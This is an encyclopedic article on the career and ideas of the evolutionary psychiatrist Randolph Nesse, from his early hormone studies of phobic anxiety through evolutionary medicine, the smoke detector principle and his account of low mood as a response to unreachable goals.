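# Randolph Nesse: career and ideas of an evolutionary psychiatrist

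## Medical training and anxiety research at Michigan, 1970 to 1990

Randolph Nesse (born 1948) is an American psychiatrist who helped found evolutionary medicine, the use of evolutionary biology to study health and disease, and evolutionary psychiatry, the part of it that deals with mental disorders. He worked at the University of Michigan for about forty years before moving to Arizona State University in 2014. He has spent his career asking why natural selection left bodies so vulnerable to disease, whereas doctors usually ask why a particular patient fell ill. He described this question to the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in *Why Did Evolution Leave Us Vulnerable to Mental Disorders?* His career is of interest partly because he came to the question from within conventional biological psychiatry. In his early research, he measured hormones in the blood of people who had consented to being frightened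 in order to help them.

### Two ways to explain a panic attack

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, some of the differences pass from parent to offspring, and some of those help their bearers leave more descendants. Over many generations, the helpful variants become common. Biologists use the word fitness for success in passing on genes. Fitness is different from health or happiness, and a trait can raise fitness while reducing both. For example, a gene that leads people to have more children will spread even if it also shortens their lives. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection shaped because it raised fitness in past environments, so a fear of snakes can be an adaptation even in someone who lives in a city without snakes.

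A panic attack is a sudden surge of terror with a pounding heart, shortness of breath and a strong urge to get away. A proximate explanation describes how the attack works and develops in an individual, including which brain circuits and nerves are active and how the person interprets the symptoms. Nesse described one such mechanism to Aftab. People who have had attacks start to watch for the next one. When they notice a slightly fast heartbeat or a little breathlessness, they become anxious, which speeds the heart further and makes them more anxious, until they have a full attack.

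An evolutionary explanation covers why humans have this machinery at all. In this case, it would be that ancestors who fled from a predator instantly and at full effort survived more often than those who stayed calm. This explanation concerns the trait's history and its effects on fitness, and it would hold even if nobody had traced the nerves involved.

The two accounts complement each other. The value of escaping from predators can help explain why people have the circuitry, which a map of it cannot do, but it doesn't explain why one woman panics in the supermarket every week while her sister does not. In *Proximate and evolutionary studies of anxiety, stress and depression*, Nesse attributed part of the confusion about these states to researchers who had neither distinguished the two kinds of explanation nor combined them. He expected a combined account to help separate normal from pathological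 anxiety.

It is easy to slide from "panic is useful" to "panic disorder is useful", and Nesse rejects the second claim. Disorders harm fitness, in his view, and natural selection did not shape them. What needs an evolutionary explanation is the vulnerability, meaning the trait that leaves the whole species open to the disorder. (His later smoke detector principle is one attempt to explain why an alarm that works well should go off so often for nothing.)

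### Training and posts

Nesse studied at Carleton College in Minnesota from 1966 to 1970, then went to medical school at Michigan, where he received his M.D. in 1974. He stayed for his residency and was chief resident in psychiatry in its final year. According to his curriculum vitae, he then held all his faculty posts in a single department, becoming an instructor in 1977, assistant professor in 1979, associate professor in 1985 and, after half a year as a visitor at Stanford, full professor in July 1993.

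Nesse spent much of this time on teaching and clinical administration. He directed the education of residents and fellows from 1981 to 1986, and the department named him teacher of the year three times. He was associate director of the Anxiety Disorders Program from December 1986 to 1993. He had helped to start the clinic alongside his hormone research, and CARTA, a research centre on human origins at the University of California, San Diego, describes it as one of the first of its kind in the world. For part of the same period he also ran the adult outpatient division.

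His grants were typical of a conventional biological psychiatrist. The National Institutes of Health paid for work on adrenaline-related markers of panic disorder between 1989 and 1992, and in the early 1990s he took part in drug studies of anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder funded by Eli Lilly, Pfizer, Glaxo and Warner-Lambert. By then he had been publishing on evolution for years, so his evolutionary work overlapped with his laboratory research.

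### Measuring fear

Nesse began the laboratory work while still a resident, under George Curtis, a Michigan psychiatrist. Strong anxiety is hard to study in people because it is wrong to terrify volunteers, and the mild stresses that ethics allows, such as mental arithmetic, may not produce much fear. Curtis's group therefore studied a treatment called "flooding in vivo", in which a therapist quickly brings a phobic patient into contact with the real object of the phobia, such as a spider, and maintains contact until the fear subsides. Curtis, Nesse and colleagues (1976) described the method as rapid, safe, simple and effective in *Flooding in vivo as research tool and treatment method for phobias*. It suited research because the anxiety had a definite trigger and the experimenter could turn it on and off.

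In their preliminary report, they wrote that curing a phobia does not expose the patient to something worse. This mattered because many psychoanalysts then believed a phobia protected the patient from deeper trouble, and if they were right, removing it quickly would be reckless. They also reported that anxious people do not necessarily secrete cortisol.

The body controls cortisol through a chain of signals called the HPA axis. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland to release the hormone ACTH, which causes the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Because cortisol rises in healthy people under stress, researchers generally assumed that intense fear would activate the HPA axis.

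The time of day complicates any test of this, because cortisol is high around waking and very low late in the evening. In another 1976 paper, the group reported flooding sessions held at the low point of the cycle. The patients became anxious and the treatment worked, but the adrenal cortex was not activated. Because a system that is barely active at that hour might be slow to respond, the group repeated the procedure at the peak of the cycle, in a 1978 paper subtitled "Reappraisal of a classical hypothesis". In *Systemic Hormonal and Physiological Abnormalities in Anxiety Disorders*, Cameron and Nesse (1988) reviewed both papers and later work. They concluded that acute phobic anxiety is accompanied by a rise in cortisol in some circumstances but not in others, a weaker but better supported claim than "fear does not raise cortisol".

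The group also studied other hormones. In *Plasma Growth Hormone* (1979), Curtis, Nesse and colleagues found a rise in growth hormone on at least one of two occasions in 8 of 11 subjects. The average rise was larger the second time, although the subjects said they were less afraid, and some who were clearly very frightened had no rise at all. The design is clearest in the prolactin study, *Anxiety Induced by Flooding Therapy for Phobias* (1980), by Nesse, Curtis and colleagues. Eight people with severe phobias of insects and small animals attended five three-hour sessions and gave blood at regular intervals. Flooding took place only in the middle hour of the third and fourth sessions, so each person's calm hours served as a comparison. Prolactin did not change. In *Phobic anxiety does not affect plasma levels of thyroid stimulating hormone* (1982), Nesse, Curtis and Brown used the same five-session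 pattern with nine subjects, took blood every twenty minutes, and found no specific response in any of them.

In 1985 Nesse, Curtis and three others published a paper on endocrine and cardiovascular responses during phobic anxiety. Catecholamines (such as adrenaline and noradrenaline) and insulin rose, but glucagon, which opposes insulin, did not. Growth hormone rose in some patients. On his website Nesse describes the paper as the definitive summary of his work on the subject and says its most interesting result was the inconsistency between individuals. Some patients had no cortisol response despite massive fear and a large catecholamine response. In others cortisol changed, but out of step with the other hormones. Nesse drew the "deep conclusion" that intense subjective anxiety has no tightly wired, consistent hormonal response.

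Nesse also studied the reverse dissociation with Monica Starkman and others, in patients with pheochromocytoma, a tumour that releases large amounts of catecholamines into the blood. He commented that even huge catecholamine levels do not guarantee intense subjective states, though the patients should have been in constant terror if these chemicals alone produced fear. In a separate 1984 paper on panic patients, Nesse and his colleagues reported that beta receptors, one of the types of receptor on which adrenaline acts, were less sensitive than normal in anxious patients. This counted against a plausible explanation for why some patients become agitated when they start an antidepressant, which was that their beta receptors are oversensitive.

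The flooding studies had only eight or eleven participants, so they could have missed a modest average rise in cortisol. The individual cases are harder to dismiss, because one terrified person with flat cortisol is enough to show that terror does not always raise it. Mayer, Snodgrass and colleagues (2017), in *The psychology of HPA axis activation*, later measured ACTH and cortisol in 46 people exposed to what they feared, 32 with spider or snake phobias and 14 with claustrophobia. In each pair of participants, one controlled the pace of the exposure and the other received the same exposure without control. The participants felt intense distress with no matching rise in either hormone. Having control made no difference to the hormones, though people who felt in control had lower cortisol. Curtis was a co-author, so this was not an independent replication, but the sample was several times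 larger than the early ones.

Anxiety and cortisol may still be connected. Cameron and Nesse listed studies in which caffeine made people anxious and raised their cortisol, though caffeine may have acted on the hormone system directly. In unexpected panic attacks, cortisol rose inconsistently, but the rise seemed to go with the severity of the attack. The safest reading is that subjective fear and the state of the HPA axis are poor guides to each other.

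### From the clinic to evolution

By his own account, Nesse turned to Darwin because of disputes within psychiatry, not because of his untidy hormone data. He told Aftab that as an assistant professor in the early 1980s, he was worn down by the battles between the psychoanalysts and the biological psychiatrists who were replacing them. So many clever people were arguing to no purpose that he thought some common foundation must be missing. The quarrel was also a practical matter for him because he was in charge of residents' training.

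Nesse met a group at the university's Museum of Natural History who studied animal behaviour under the evolutionary biologist Richard Alexander. They assumed that a psychiatrist would know the subject well, and he had to admit that he did not. They explained that a full biological account of anything has to cover both its mechanism and how natural selection shaped it. Nesse recalls being shocked to realise that his education had "ignored half of biology". The group also corrected a theory of ageing he had held since college, and that correction started the research that led him to George Williams.

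"An evolutionary perspective on psychiatry", a six-page paper published in *Comprehensive Psychiatry* in 1984, was part of this search for common ground. In it, Nesse argued that evolutionary biology could give the rival schools the shared scientific basis for understanding mental disorders that they lacked. He soon came to think that he had started in the wrong place. He told Aftab that many of the paper's ideas still hold up, but that he could not hope to explain mental disorders, or persuade other psychiatrists, before he understood why natural selection had left people vulnerable to disease in general.

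Adaptive explanations were also under suspicion at the time. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin had attacked the practice of treating every trait as an adaptation and inventing a use for it. Nesse regards their article as a rhetorical masterpiece that set back the evolutionary study of behaviour by a decade, because it left many readers thinking that all such work is storytelling. That seems a little harsh, since the danger they pointed to is real and Nesse himself warns students against it. Still, each adaptive explanation has to be judged separately, and panic is a better candidate for one than most traits.

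Nesse's clinical specialty was panic. In "An evolutionary perspective on panic disorder and agoraphobia", published in *Ethology and Sociobiology* in 1987, he described a panic attack as an adaptive emergency reaction that prepares the body to flee for its life, but is triggered when there is no danger. On this view, agoraphobia, the fear of open or crowded places and of being far from home, makes more sense than it would as a random malfunction. An animal that has just escaped a predator does well to avoid the place where it happened and stay close to shelter, and a person who has had a panic attack in a shop avoids the shop in much the same way.

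The racing heart, fast breathing and urge to escape all fit this account, but the hormone findings fit it less well. If panic is the body's emergency reaction, adrenaline should surge, yet Cameron and Nesse reported that in unexpected attacks adrenaline did not change and noradrenaline hardly did. They counted the lack of an adrenaline rise among the apparent differences between abnormal anxiety and normal stress. Posture and activity may account for some of it, since a patient who panics while sitting is not physically active. Cameron and Nesse also warned that research on stress in healthy people might concern entirely different mechanisms from those in anxiety disorders, whereas the idea of panic as a false alarm assumes a good deal of overlap between the two.

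Nesse later recognised that the emergency-reaction idea was also incomplete. It explains the capacity to panic, but a single false alarm is not a disorder. By his own account, he took another decade to see how fear of further attacks feeds a cycle of watchfulness and arousal that turns an attack into panic disorder. This proximate mechanism completed the evolutionary explanation he had started with.

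### The Human Behavior and Evolution Society

In the 1980s, researchers with such interests had few places to present their work. Most psychiatrists did not know evolutionary biology, and the people who did were scattered across zoology, anthropology and psychology departments. Nesse and colleagues on Michigan's main campus organised a programme on evolution and human behaviour, and Ann Arbor hosted two conferences on the subject, in April and October 1988. Nesse and Bobbi Low, a behavioural ecologist at Michigan, wrote up both for *Ethology and Sociobiology*.

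The Human Behavior and Evolution Society grew out of these conferences and gave the field a permanent organisation. Nesse co-founded it, served as its second president in 1990 and 1991, and chaired its publications committee from 1992 to 2005. The society covered the evolutionary study of human behaviour as a whole, and psychiatry was a small part of it.

Other psychiatrists shared Nesse's interest in evolution. Michael McGuire, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied the behaviour and brain chemistry of monkeys. Isaac Marks, in London, was a leading figure in treating phobias by exposure, the family of methods that includes flooding, and so knew the same kinds of patients and fears as Nesse. Alfonso Troisi, in Rome, applied the methods of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, to psychiatric patients. In 1992 the four men published "Evolutionary biology: A basic science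 for psychiatry" in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*, with McGuire as first author and Nesse as third. Nesse did not arrive alone at the idea in the title, that psychiatrists should be taught evolution alongside subjects like physiology, but it became the claim he repeated most often in later years.

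## Work with George Williams, "Why We Get Sick" and the move to Arizona State

### Why animals age

The theory of ageing that the Michigan biologists corrected came from a paper Nesse wrote in college. Patrick Milburn, a biology teacher at Carleton, had encouraged his students to take on a hard topic, and Nesse chose to ask why natural selection had not eliminated ageing. Individuals differ genetically in how fast they age, so the genes for slow ageing should have replaced the others long ago. After days in the libraries of Minneapolis and St Paul, he decided that ageing helps the species, because a limit on individual lives lets it evolve faster when the environment changes. When he finally told his new friends at the museum, they "laughed and laughed", he recalled to the biologist David Sloan Wilson (2016) in *Evolutionary Medicine Comes of Age*.

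The flaw is that selection among individuals works faster than selection among species. An animal with a gene for living and breeding longer leaves more offspring than its short-lived neighbours, so the gene spreads whether or not the species benefits. The biologists told Nesse to read a 1957 paper by George Williams, an evolutionary biologist who taught at Stony Brook in New York.

Williams's argument starts from the fact that predators, hunger and infection would kill some adults every year even if animals never aged. If they killed a tenth each year, about 350 of every 1,000 adults would be alive after ten years and about 40 after thirty. A gene that acts at the start of adulthood would therefore affect all 1,000, while one that acts thirty years later would affect about 40. Because some genes have several effects (pleiotropy), a gene with a small benefit in youth can spread even if it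 does severe harm in old age. Williams imagined one that changes how the body handles calcium, strengthening bones in youth but blocking arteries in old age.

J.B.S. Haldane and Peter Medawar had offered a more widely accepted explanation, which did not require the genes that cause ageing to have any benefit. They held that nearly all wild animals die before they are old enough to decline, so selection cannot remove genes whose harm comes late. Nesse saw that the two theories predict different death rates. If selection cannot act on ageing, a wild adult's risk of dying should stay the same from year to year. A risk that rises with age would mean that ageing reduces fitness in the wild, and the survival of the genes would need another explanation.

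Nesse checked this using life tables, which record how many of an initial 1,000 animals survive to each age. In *Life Table Tests of Evolutionary Theories of Senescence* (1988), he compared each wild population with an imaginary one whose adults kept dying at the rate found at sexual maturity, as if they never aged. He added up the years of adult life in the imaginary population (H) and the real one (A), then calculated the share of reproductive years lost to ageing, I = (H − A) / H. For male impala, I was about 0.68, so an impala that did not age would have roughly three times as many reproductive years as a real one.

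The cost was 0.86 in Dall sheep, 0.75 in hippopotamuses and 0.57 in barnacles, but only 0.05 in caribou and close to zero in most of the birds. Nesse concluded that pleiotropic genes seemed important in large mammals and unimportant in birds, but he called this conclusion preliminary. Good life tables were so scarce that he could not sample them at random. A population that had recently lost its main predator would also show ageing, because selection would not yet have had time to act on it, but he doubted this had happened to so many species at once.

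High values of I show that ageing reduces fitness in the wild, which rules out the simplest version of the Haldane and Medawar theory. But pleiotropy may not be the reason, because harmful late-acting mutations can also persist where selection is too weak to remove them as fast as they arise. The breeding experiments Nesse cited are more direct evidence for Williams's theory. When researchers selected fruit flies for late reproduction, the flies lived longer but produced fewer offspring early in life.

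### "The dawn of Darwinian medicine"

Nesse met Williams at a gathering on evolution and human behaviour in Ann Arbor, after publishing a couple of papers on how to test the theory of ageing. They soon began discussing what evolution could offer medicine. Williams liked problems of this sort. Nesse's *Remembering George C. Williams, 1926-2010* describes him as a man who would notice an apparent contradiction between a fact and evolutionary theory and work on it until he had resolved it.

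Williams and Nesse (1991), in *The dawn of Darwinian medicine*, extended the approach from ageing to disease in general. They argued that disciplined thinking about what traits are for can predict unsuspected facts about human biology and give new insight into the causes of illness. For infections, they proposed sorting symptoms by whether they help the patient or the parasite. A doctor has more reason to suppress a symptom that only helps the parasite spread than one that helps the patient recover.

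Williams and Nesse asked, for example, why natural selection had kept wisdom teeth and the appendix, and why it had not widened the birth canal and the coronary arteries. Nesse compares a doctor who studies only mechanisms to a mechanic, who wants to know what has gone wrong with a machine. He compares an evolutionary biologist to an engineer, who also wants to know why the design is prone to that failure. Pennisi (2011) writes in *Darwinian Medicine's Drawn-Out Dawn* that the two men wanted physicians to be "as attuned to Darwin as they have been to Pasteur".

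Nesse and Williams argued for hours over what to call the subject. Williams won with "Darwinian medicine", arguing that "evolution" can mean any kind of change. Most people in the field have since switched to "evolutionary medicine" to avoid the older name's negative associations. Nesse dislikes that name too, because it sounds like a special kind of medical practice.

Nesse thinks their book for general readers, *Why We Get Sick*, had much more impact than the paper. His curriculum vitae dates the first edition (Times Books, New York) to 1995, but his Arizona State University staff profile, *Randolph Nesse*, and some of his own articles give 1994. A release around the turn of the year would explain the discrepancy, and 1995 is the better choice because it comes from his full publication record. Weidenfeld and Nicolson published the book in London as *Evolution and Healing*.

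### Six reasons for vulnerability

Nesse's later work lists six reasons why natural selection leaves bodies vulnerable to disease. His *Ten questions for evolutionary studies of disease vulnerability* (2011) suggests where to start testing each one.

Mismatch is harm that arises because bodies and minds evolved in environments unlike the present one. Short sight, for example, becomes common within one generation of a society starting to send young children to school. Some people blame spectacles, which protect the short-sighted from the consequences of poor vision, but spectacles have done so for only a few hundred years, too short a time for the genes to have drifted to a prevalence of over 30 per cent. In any case of mismatch, Nesse would first look for a disorder that is more common in modern conditions and varies with some particular feature of them, as short sight does with schooling.

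Infections persist because pathogens evolve much faster than people do. Antibiotic resistance is the most familiar result. Selection also favours whatever helps a virus spread, even if it kills the patient, yet Nesse complains that many doctors still expect a virus to become milder the longer it has lived with its host.

Other weaknesses come from limits on what selection can do. It can modify existing structures but cannot redesign them from scratch, so food still has to cross the windpipe and people still choke. Selection also cannot stop new mutations. Cystic fibrosis, a severe inherited disease, develops in children who receive a faulty copy of one gene from each parent, and about 4 per cent of European Americans carry a single faulty copy. Experiments in mice and on intestinal cells suggest that one copy may protect against cholera or typhoid. Nesse thinks mutation may explain most of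 the prevalence, with perhaps some help from such advantages, because researchers have found about 1,400 mutations that cause the disease besides the most common one.

Sickle cell disease is a much clearer case of a trade-off. People with two copies of the sickle cell gene have the disease, people with none are vulnerable to malaria, and people with one have some protection from malaria and few symptoms. Nesse warns against using it as a model for other diseases, because the gene is recent and differs from the normal one by a single letter of DNA, and because malaria also accounts for almost all the other well-documented examples of this kind.

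Selection also favours traits that increase reproduction even when they harm health. Men would live about seven years longer on average if their metabolism and behaviour were like women's. Nesse and his colleague Daniel Kruger attribute the gap to competition for mates, which has favoured competitive ability in males more than tissue repair.

The last reason is that people mistake defences for diseases. A defence is an unpleasant but useful response to a threat, such as pain, fever, vomiting or anxiety. Lizards cannot generate a fever internally, so infected lizards crawl towards a heat source, and more of them died when experimenters prevented this. People who take drugs to lower a fever also tend to recover more slowly. Defences still cause a great deal of suffering, partly through the false alarms that Nesse's smoke detector principle describes.

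The six reasons can combine. Diseased arteries are probably due in large part to modern diets and habits, but Nesse thinks they also reflect a trade-off, because an artery lining that responds strongly to infection may be more likely to form plaques. He credits the six reasons to *Why We Get Sick*, although the book's categories are a little different: defences, infection, novel environments, genes, design compromises and evolutionary legacies. In the later list, traits that aid reproduction but harm health are a separate reason, and most of the material on genes and legacies falls under constraints or trade-offs.

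### The error of treating diseases as adaptations

On his website, Nesse says the most common and serious mistake in evolutionary medicine is viewing diseases as adaptations. Students who have just learned that fever is useful tend to ask what cancer or schizophrenia is for. He tells them to ask instead why the body's protections against cancer don't work better, or why genes that increase the risk of schizophrenia persist. The answer may well be mutation or chance.

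Trained researchers make the mistake too. In 2005 Sharon Moalem and colleagues proposed that the genes behind type 1 diabetes spread in northern Europe during the ice age because high blood sugar protects tissue from freezing. Nesse replies that these genes do not raise blood sugar directly. They lead the immune system to destroy the cells that make insulin, which meant an early death before insulin treatment existed. Another author suggested that people with acute glaucoma vomit to lower the pressure in the eye. There is no evidence that vomiting does this, and a rare disorder of adult life could hardly have shaped such a specific response.

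### Are the explanations testable, and do they help patients?

Gould and Lewontin's objection applies here too, because nobody can go back to watch a trait evolve. Critics call evolutionary explanations of vulnerability "just so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Nesse admits that his students' ideas are often "preposterous" and that researchers have not agreed on how best to test hypotheses about vulnerability. In *Ten questions*, he responds with a checklist, which he compares to a pilot's. Its steps include saying exactly what trait is being explained, considering every plausible alternative, including chance, and saying how to test each one.

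Some hypotheses have failed such tests. Margie Profet proposed in 1993 that menstruation clears pathogens from the reproductive tract. Beverly Strassmann showed three years later that menstruation is more likely to increase their number, and that shedding the lining of the womb takes less energy than maintaining it continuously. Other hypotheses have survived so far. Human breast milk contains complex sugars that babies cannot digest, which looks like a waste of calories. Harmful bacteria cannot use these sugars either, but helpful gut bacteria can, and mothers make most of them just after birth, when the baby's gut is acquiring its bacteria. Nesse regards this as strong evidence but not proof, and suggests comparing the gut bacteria of babies fed in different ways.

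Nesse now doubts a hypothesis that he and Williams proposed about why the appendix persists. They had suggested that a smaller and thinner appendix would be more prone to appendicitis, so every step towards losing it would be dangerous.

These cases are a good reply to the claim that adaptive explanations cannot be tested. They help less with traits found only in humans, because biologists cannot compare related species with and without the trait. Nesse also accepts that several explanations of a vulnerability can be true at once, so evidence for one seldom rules out another. Biology may well work this way, but accepting several explanations makes it easier to keep defending a favourite hypothesis.

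Doctors complain instead that Darwinian medicine changes little about how they treat patients. A reviewer of the book wrote in *On the origin of diseases* (Times Higher Education) that medicine keeps theories that lead to better treatments, and that Darwinian medicine "has still to prove its evolutionary fitness" by this standard. Nesse and Dawkins (2010) concede in a medical textbook that evolutionary biology has limited direct clinical implications, but add that the same is true of other basic sciences.

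Nesse is stricter than many of his critics about clinical advice. He told Wilson that recommendations should come from clinical trials. In *What is Evolutionary Medicine?* (2016), he advises patients whose doctor bases treatment directly on evolutionary theory to "find a better doctor". His position amounts to using evolutionary theory to choose which studies to do, then basing treatment on their results. For example, every doctor knows that suppressing coughing after surgery is dangerous, but there is much less evidence on when to block ordinary diarrhoea or a runny nose, and someone who sees these as possible defences has a reason to find out.

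He also points to chemotherapy schedules, based on competition between tumour cells, that greatly extended the lives of mice with cancer, and to models suggesting that "take every pill in the bottle" may be bad advice for antibiotics. These results from mice and models are a reason to run trials in patients, but they don't yet meet the reviewer's standard.

### Getting evolution into medical schools

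In 2006 Nesse, Stephen Stearns and Gilbert Omenn published an editorial in *Science* called "Medicine needs evolution". Nesse then helped organise a colloquium on evolution in health and medicine at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington in April 2009. The next year the Academy's journal published the papers, including one by Nesse and twelve colleagues on making evolutionary biology a basic science for medicine.

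He also lobbied in person, often agreeing to lecture at a university only if the dean or the head of the curriculum was interested in discussing the teaching of evolution. They always began by asking how it would improve patient care. At first he gave practical examples, but later he asked why evolution should have to pass a test that nobody applies to embryology or biochemistry. This is a fair point about consistency, but it does not show that evolution deserves teaching hours more than some other subject does. Several deans told him privately that they feared complaints from evangelical students and the loss of donations.

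Hidaka, Asghar and colleagues, including Nesse, surveyed the teaching of evolution in *The status of evolutionary medicine education in North American medical schools* (2015). They wrote to the curriculum deans of all 153 schools in 2013 and heard from 60. Of the 48 who answered a question about controversy, 23 expected more teaching of evolution to cause some, but only 5 thought controversy could make such teaching harder to add. A shortage of teachers looks like the bigger obstacle, because more than half of the schools that answered had no faculty member with a doctorate in evolutionary biology.

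The share of schools covering each of nine topics was on average 44 percentage points higher than in a similar survey in 2003, but that figure includes topics "covered briefly" and falls to 6 if only moderate or deep coverage counts. Coverage of mismatch, for instance, rose from 30 to 94 per cent of schools when brief coverage was included. The comparison is also imperfect because the earlier survey listed the topics without explaining them.

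The deans reported a median of six hours on evolutionary topics, but Nesse told Wilson in 2016 that only a few medical schools had even one lecture on evolution. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the deans counted lectures on subjects such as antibiotic resistance, which nearly every school covers and which a lecturer can teach with very little evolutionary theory.

A new subject also needs some agreement on what to teach. For *Core principles of evolutionary medicine*, Grunspan, Nesse and colleagues (2017) sent four surveys to 56 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately and see summaries of the group's views between rounds, so that senior people cannot sway the rest. Fourteen principles won the support of at least 80 per cent of those who replied, and these include all six of Nesse's reasons for vulnerability in some form. Only 28 people answered the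 last survey, and the organisers had chosen the panel from within the field, so the result shows what evolutionary medicine's own experts think is important, but not whether people outside the field should agree.

Undergraduate teaching has developed faster, at least at large universities. In *The state of evolutionary medicine in undergraduate education*, Grunspan, Moeller and colleagues (2019) found a general course on the subject at 56 per cent of 116 American research universities, but at only 2 per cent of 80 other institutions. Nesse and others also persuaded the organisers of the American medical school entrance exam to include questions on evolution. Teaching in medical schools remains uneven. In *Evolutionary medicine and psychiatry in medical education*, Brar, Ní Mhuircheartaigh and colleagues (2026) found only 19 relevant papers, five of which evaluated teaching or teaching tools.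 Most of the courses were short, and the evaluations mainly measured what students knew and thought, so there is still little evidence on whether the training makes better doctors.

### Arizona State

Nesse had directed a programme on evolution and human adaptation at Michigan since 1996, but Arizona State University offered him a whole centre. According to ASU News' *Evolutionary medicine expert joins ASU faculty*, the idea arose when he talked with Robert Page, later the university's provost, at an academic meeting. Page was building programmes with the Mayo Clinic, and Nesse wanted to teach evolution to doctors. Nesse told Wilson that he had doubted the university would keep its large promises. Friends who had recently moved there, including the anthropologists Kim Hill and Joan Silk, reassured him.

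In January 2014 Nesse became founding director of Arizona State's Center for Evolution, Medicine and Public Health, which soon shortened its name to the Center for Evolution and Medicine. By 2016 it had 12 faculty members, and its stated aim was to establish evolutionary biology as a basic science for medicine worldwide. It was also paying for free teaching materials, including an album of rap songs about evolution and medicine by Baba Brinkman. In 2018 and 2019 Nesse taught a course for students at the Mayo Clinic's medical school, which brought him closer to his original aim than most of the centre's undergraduate teaching did.

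Over the same years he built up an organisation for researchers elsewhere, the International Society for Evolution, Medicine and Public Health. He was its founding president from 2014 to 2017 and president again in 2018 and 2019. He also led a related foundation, which sponsored an Oxford University Press journal edited by Stearns and an online review edited by Nesse. He stepped down as the centre's director in July 2019 but continued to supervise students at Arizona State University. The university lists research, new courses, conferences and workshops as the centre's main activities.

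## Emotions, mental disorder and "Good Reasons for Bad Feelings"

### Why most alarms are false

In papers of 2001 and 2005, Nesse argued that a good defence often goes off when it isn't needed. He named this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with false alarms from burnt toast to have a detector that will react to a fire. The principle would explain why doctors can routinely block pain, fever and coughing and seldom harm their patients, which is odd if natural selection shaped these defences to protect people.

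Suppose an animal hears a noise that may have come from a lion. If it flees, it loses C whether or not the lion is there. If it stays, it loses H if there is a lion and nothing if there isn't. If the probability of a lion is p, the average loss from staying is pH, so fleeing is better whenever C < pH, or equivalently p > C/H.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) sets the loss from fleeing at 100 calories and the loss from an attack at 10,000, so fleeing is worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. An animal that hears 100 noises, each with a 2 per cent chance of being a lion, loses 10,000 calories if it always flees and can expect to lose 20,000, from two attacks, if it never does. Fleeing is better, even though on average 98 of the 100 flights are unnecessary. When the chance is exactly 1 per cent, the expected loss is the same either way, and 99 of every 100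 alarms are false.

Nesse writes that 99 per cent of responses in his example will be false alarms, but this holds only for noises at the threshold for fleeing. The animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to be lions. If it heard 100 noises at the threshold and ten with a 50 per cent chance of being lions, about 94 per cent of its 110 alarms would be false. The overall share depends on how often each kind of noise occurs. Still, false alarms easily outnumber real ones when a false alarm does little harm, a result Nesse could not at first believe.

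The formula assumes that fleeing gives complete protection. If it prevented only half the harm, the threshold would double. The formula also treats the alarm as all-or-none, which suits panic better than pain or fever. Nesse's 2005 paper *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* deals with graded responses separately. C and H must be measured in the same units, ultimately fitness, for which calories are only a stand-in. C must also stay the same however many alarms came before, which stops being true if an animal flees so often that it cannot eat.

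The calculation shows that a well-designed alarm can go off mostly when there is no danger, but it does not establish that any particular patient's alarm is well designed, because nobody has measured C, H and p for ancestral humans and a faulty alarm would also produce many false alarms.

### Treating a normal response

A normal false alarm can still deserve treatment. It hurts as much as a real one and does no good on that occasion, and natural selection set the threshold to benefit genes, not to keep people comfortable. Blocking the response is usually safe, partly because the body has other protections, but it can be dangerous when the threat is real. For example, a cough suppressant can kill a patient with pneumonia.

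The sensitivity of these alarms also changes with experience. Nesse (2023) argues in *Evolutionary psychiatry* that repeated panic attacks act as evidence of a dangerous environment, so the system starts to respond faster and to smaller cues. This would have helped someone who kept meeting lions, but in a patient whose attacks are all false alarms, the added sensitivity makes another attack more likely. Nesse tells patients who worry that medication will "just cover over the symptoms" that several months without attacks can reset the system to a sensitivity that suits a safe environment.

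Too little anxiety can be a disorder, just as too much can. Nesse calls the deficiency hypophobia. He complains that researchers neglect it because people who have it never ask for treatment and instead end up in accident wards, unemployment lines and courts.

### What low mood might be for

In "Is depression an adaptation?" (2000), Nesse argued that low mood, with its loss of energy and hope, helps when effort is likely to be wasted. A forager who keeps searching a valley with no food uses up energy and takes risks for nothing. Low mood reduces that effort. It also stops the forager from rushing to another valley that may be no better, since starting again somewhere new takes a lot of energy.

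Nesse's 2023 review describes what happens when efforts to reach a goal keep failing. At first, low mood leads a person to wait or consider other ways of reaching it. If these fail too, motivation falls further and pessimism leads the person to pursue something else. But if there is nothing else to pursue, or the goal matters too much to abandon, such as getting a child off drugs, the person keeps trying. Ordinary low mood then grows into clinical depression, which makes the goal even harder to reach.

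A checklist of stressful events can miss a possible reason for a patient's depression. One of Nesse's patients insisted she had no reason to be depressed, because she had just taken a job at a brokerage firm for three times her old salary. She was reluctant to talk about the art career she had given up for it.

The claim that low mood can be useful is different from the claim that depression is useful, just as with panic and panic disorder. Nesse's wording has not always distinguished the two claims. In the 2000 article he called depression "a state shaped to cope with unpropitious situations". The 2023 review instead presents depression as an extreme version of such states, and mood disorders as failures of the system that controls those states.

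Nesse thinks unreachable goals explain only some depression. He told Aftab that only about a third of the depressed patients he evaluated were trapped pursuing one. In 1934 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis had divided his own cases into three roughly equal groups: responses to a current situation, excessive or distorted responses, and episodes unrelated to anything happening at the time. Nesse's experience was similar, but he wants controlled studies of population samples, because different clinics see different patients.

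Nesse cites studies in which depression often faded once people truly gave up a major goal. These studies are the best support for his account, because finding depressed people stuck with failing projects would not show which came first. But the advice to give up such a goal is still hard to follow. Aftab replied that most of his patients in this position are too drained to change anything until medication or psychotherapy has begun to work.

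The theory also casts doubt on a standard laboratory test for antidepressants, the Porsolt test, which measures how long a rat keeps swimming in a beaker of water. Drugs that reduce depression make rats swim longer. But rats that stop swimming float with their noses above the surface, which in the wild would be a better way to avoid drowning than struggling, so stopping need not be a sign of despair. Nesse suggests looking for new drugs by studying how animals persist when a goal brings no reward.

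### Different troubles, different symptoms

Other researchers have proposed that depression is a plea for help, a signal of surrender after losing a fight over status, or a way to save energy during an infection. Nesse thinks these explanations are compatible, because related states could have helped in different bad situations. If so, the symptoms should vary with the situation.

Matthew Keller and Nesse tested this prediction in a 2006 paper. They asked 445 people which depressive symptoms had followed a recent bad event. Guilt, rumination, tiredness and pessimism were prominent after failed efforts, and crying, sadness and a wish for support after social losses. They then randomly assigned 113 students to imagine either a major failure or the death of a loved one, and found the same differences.

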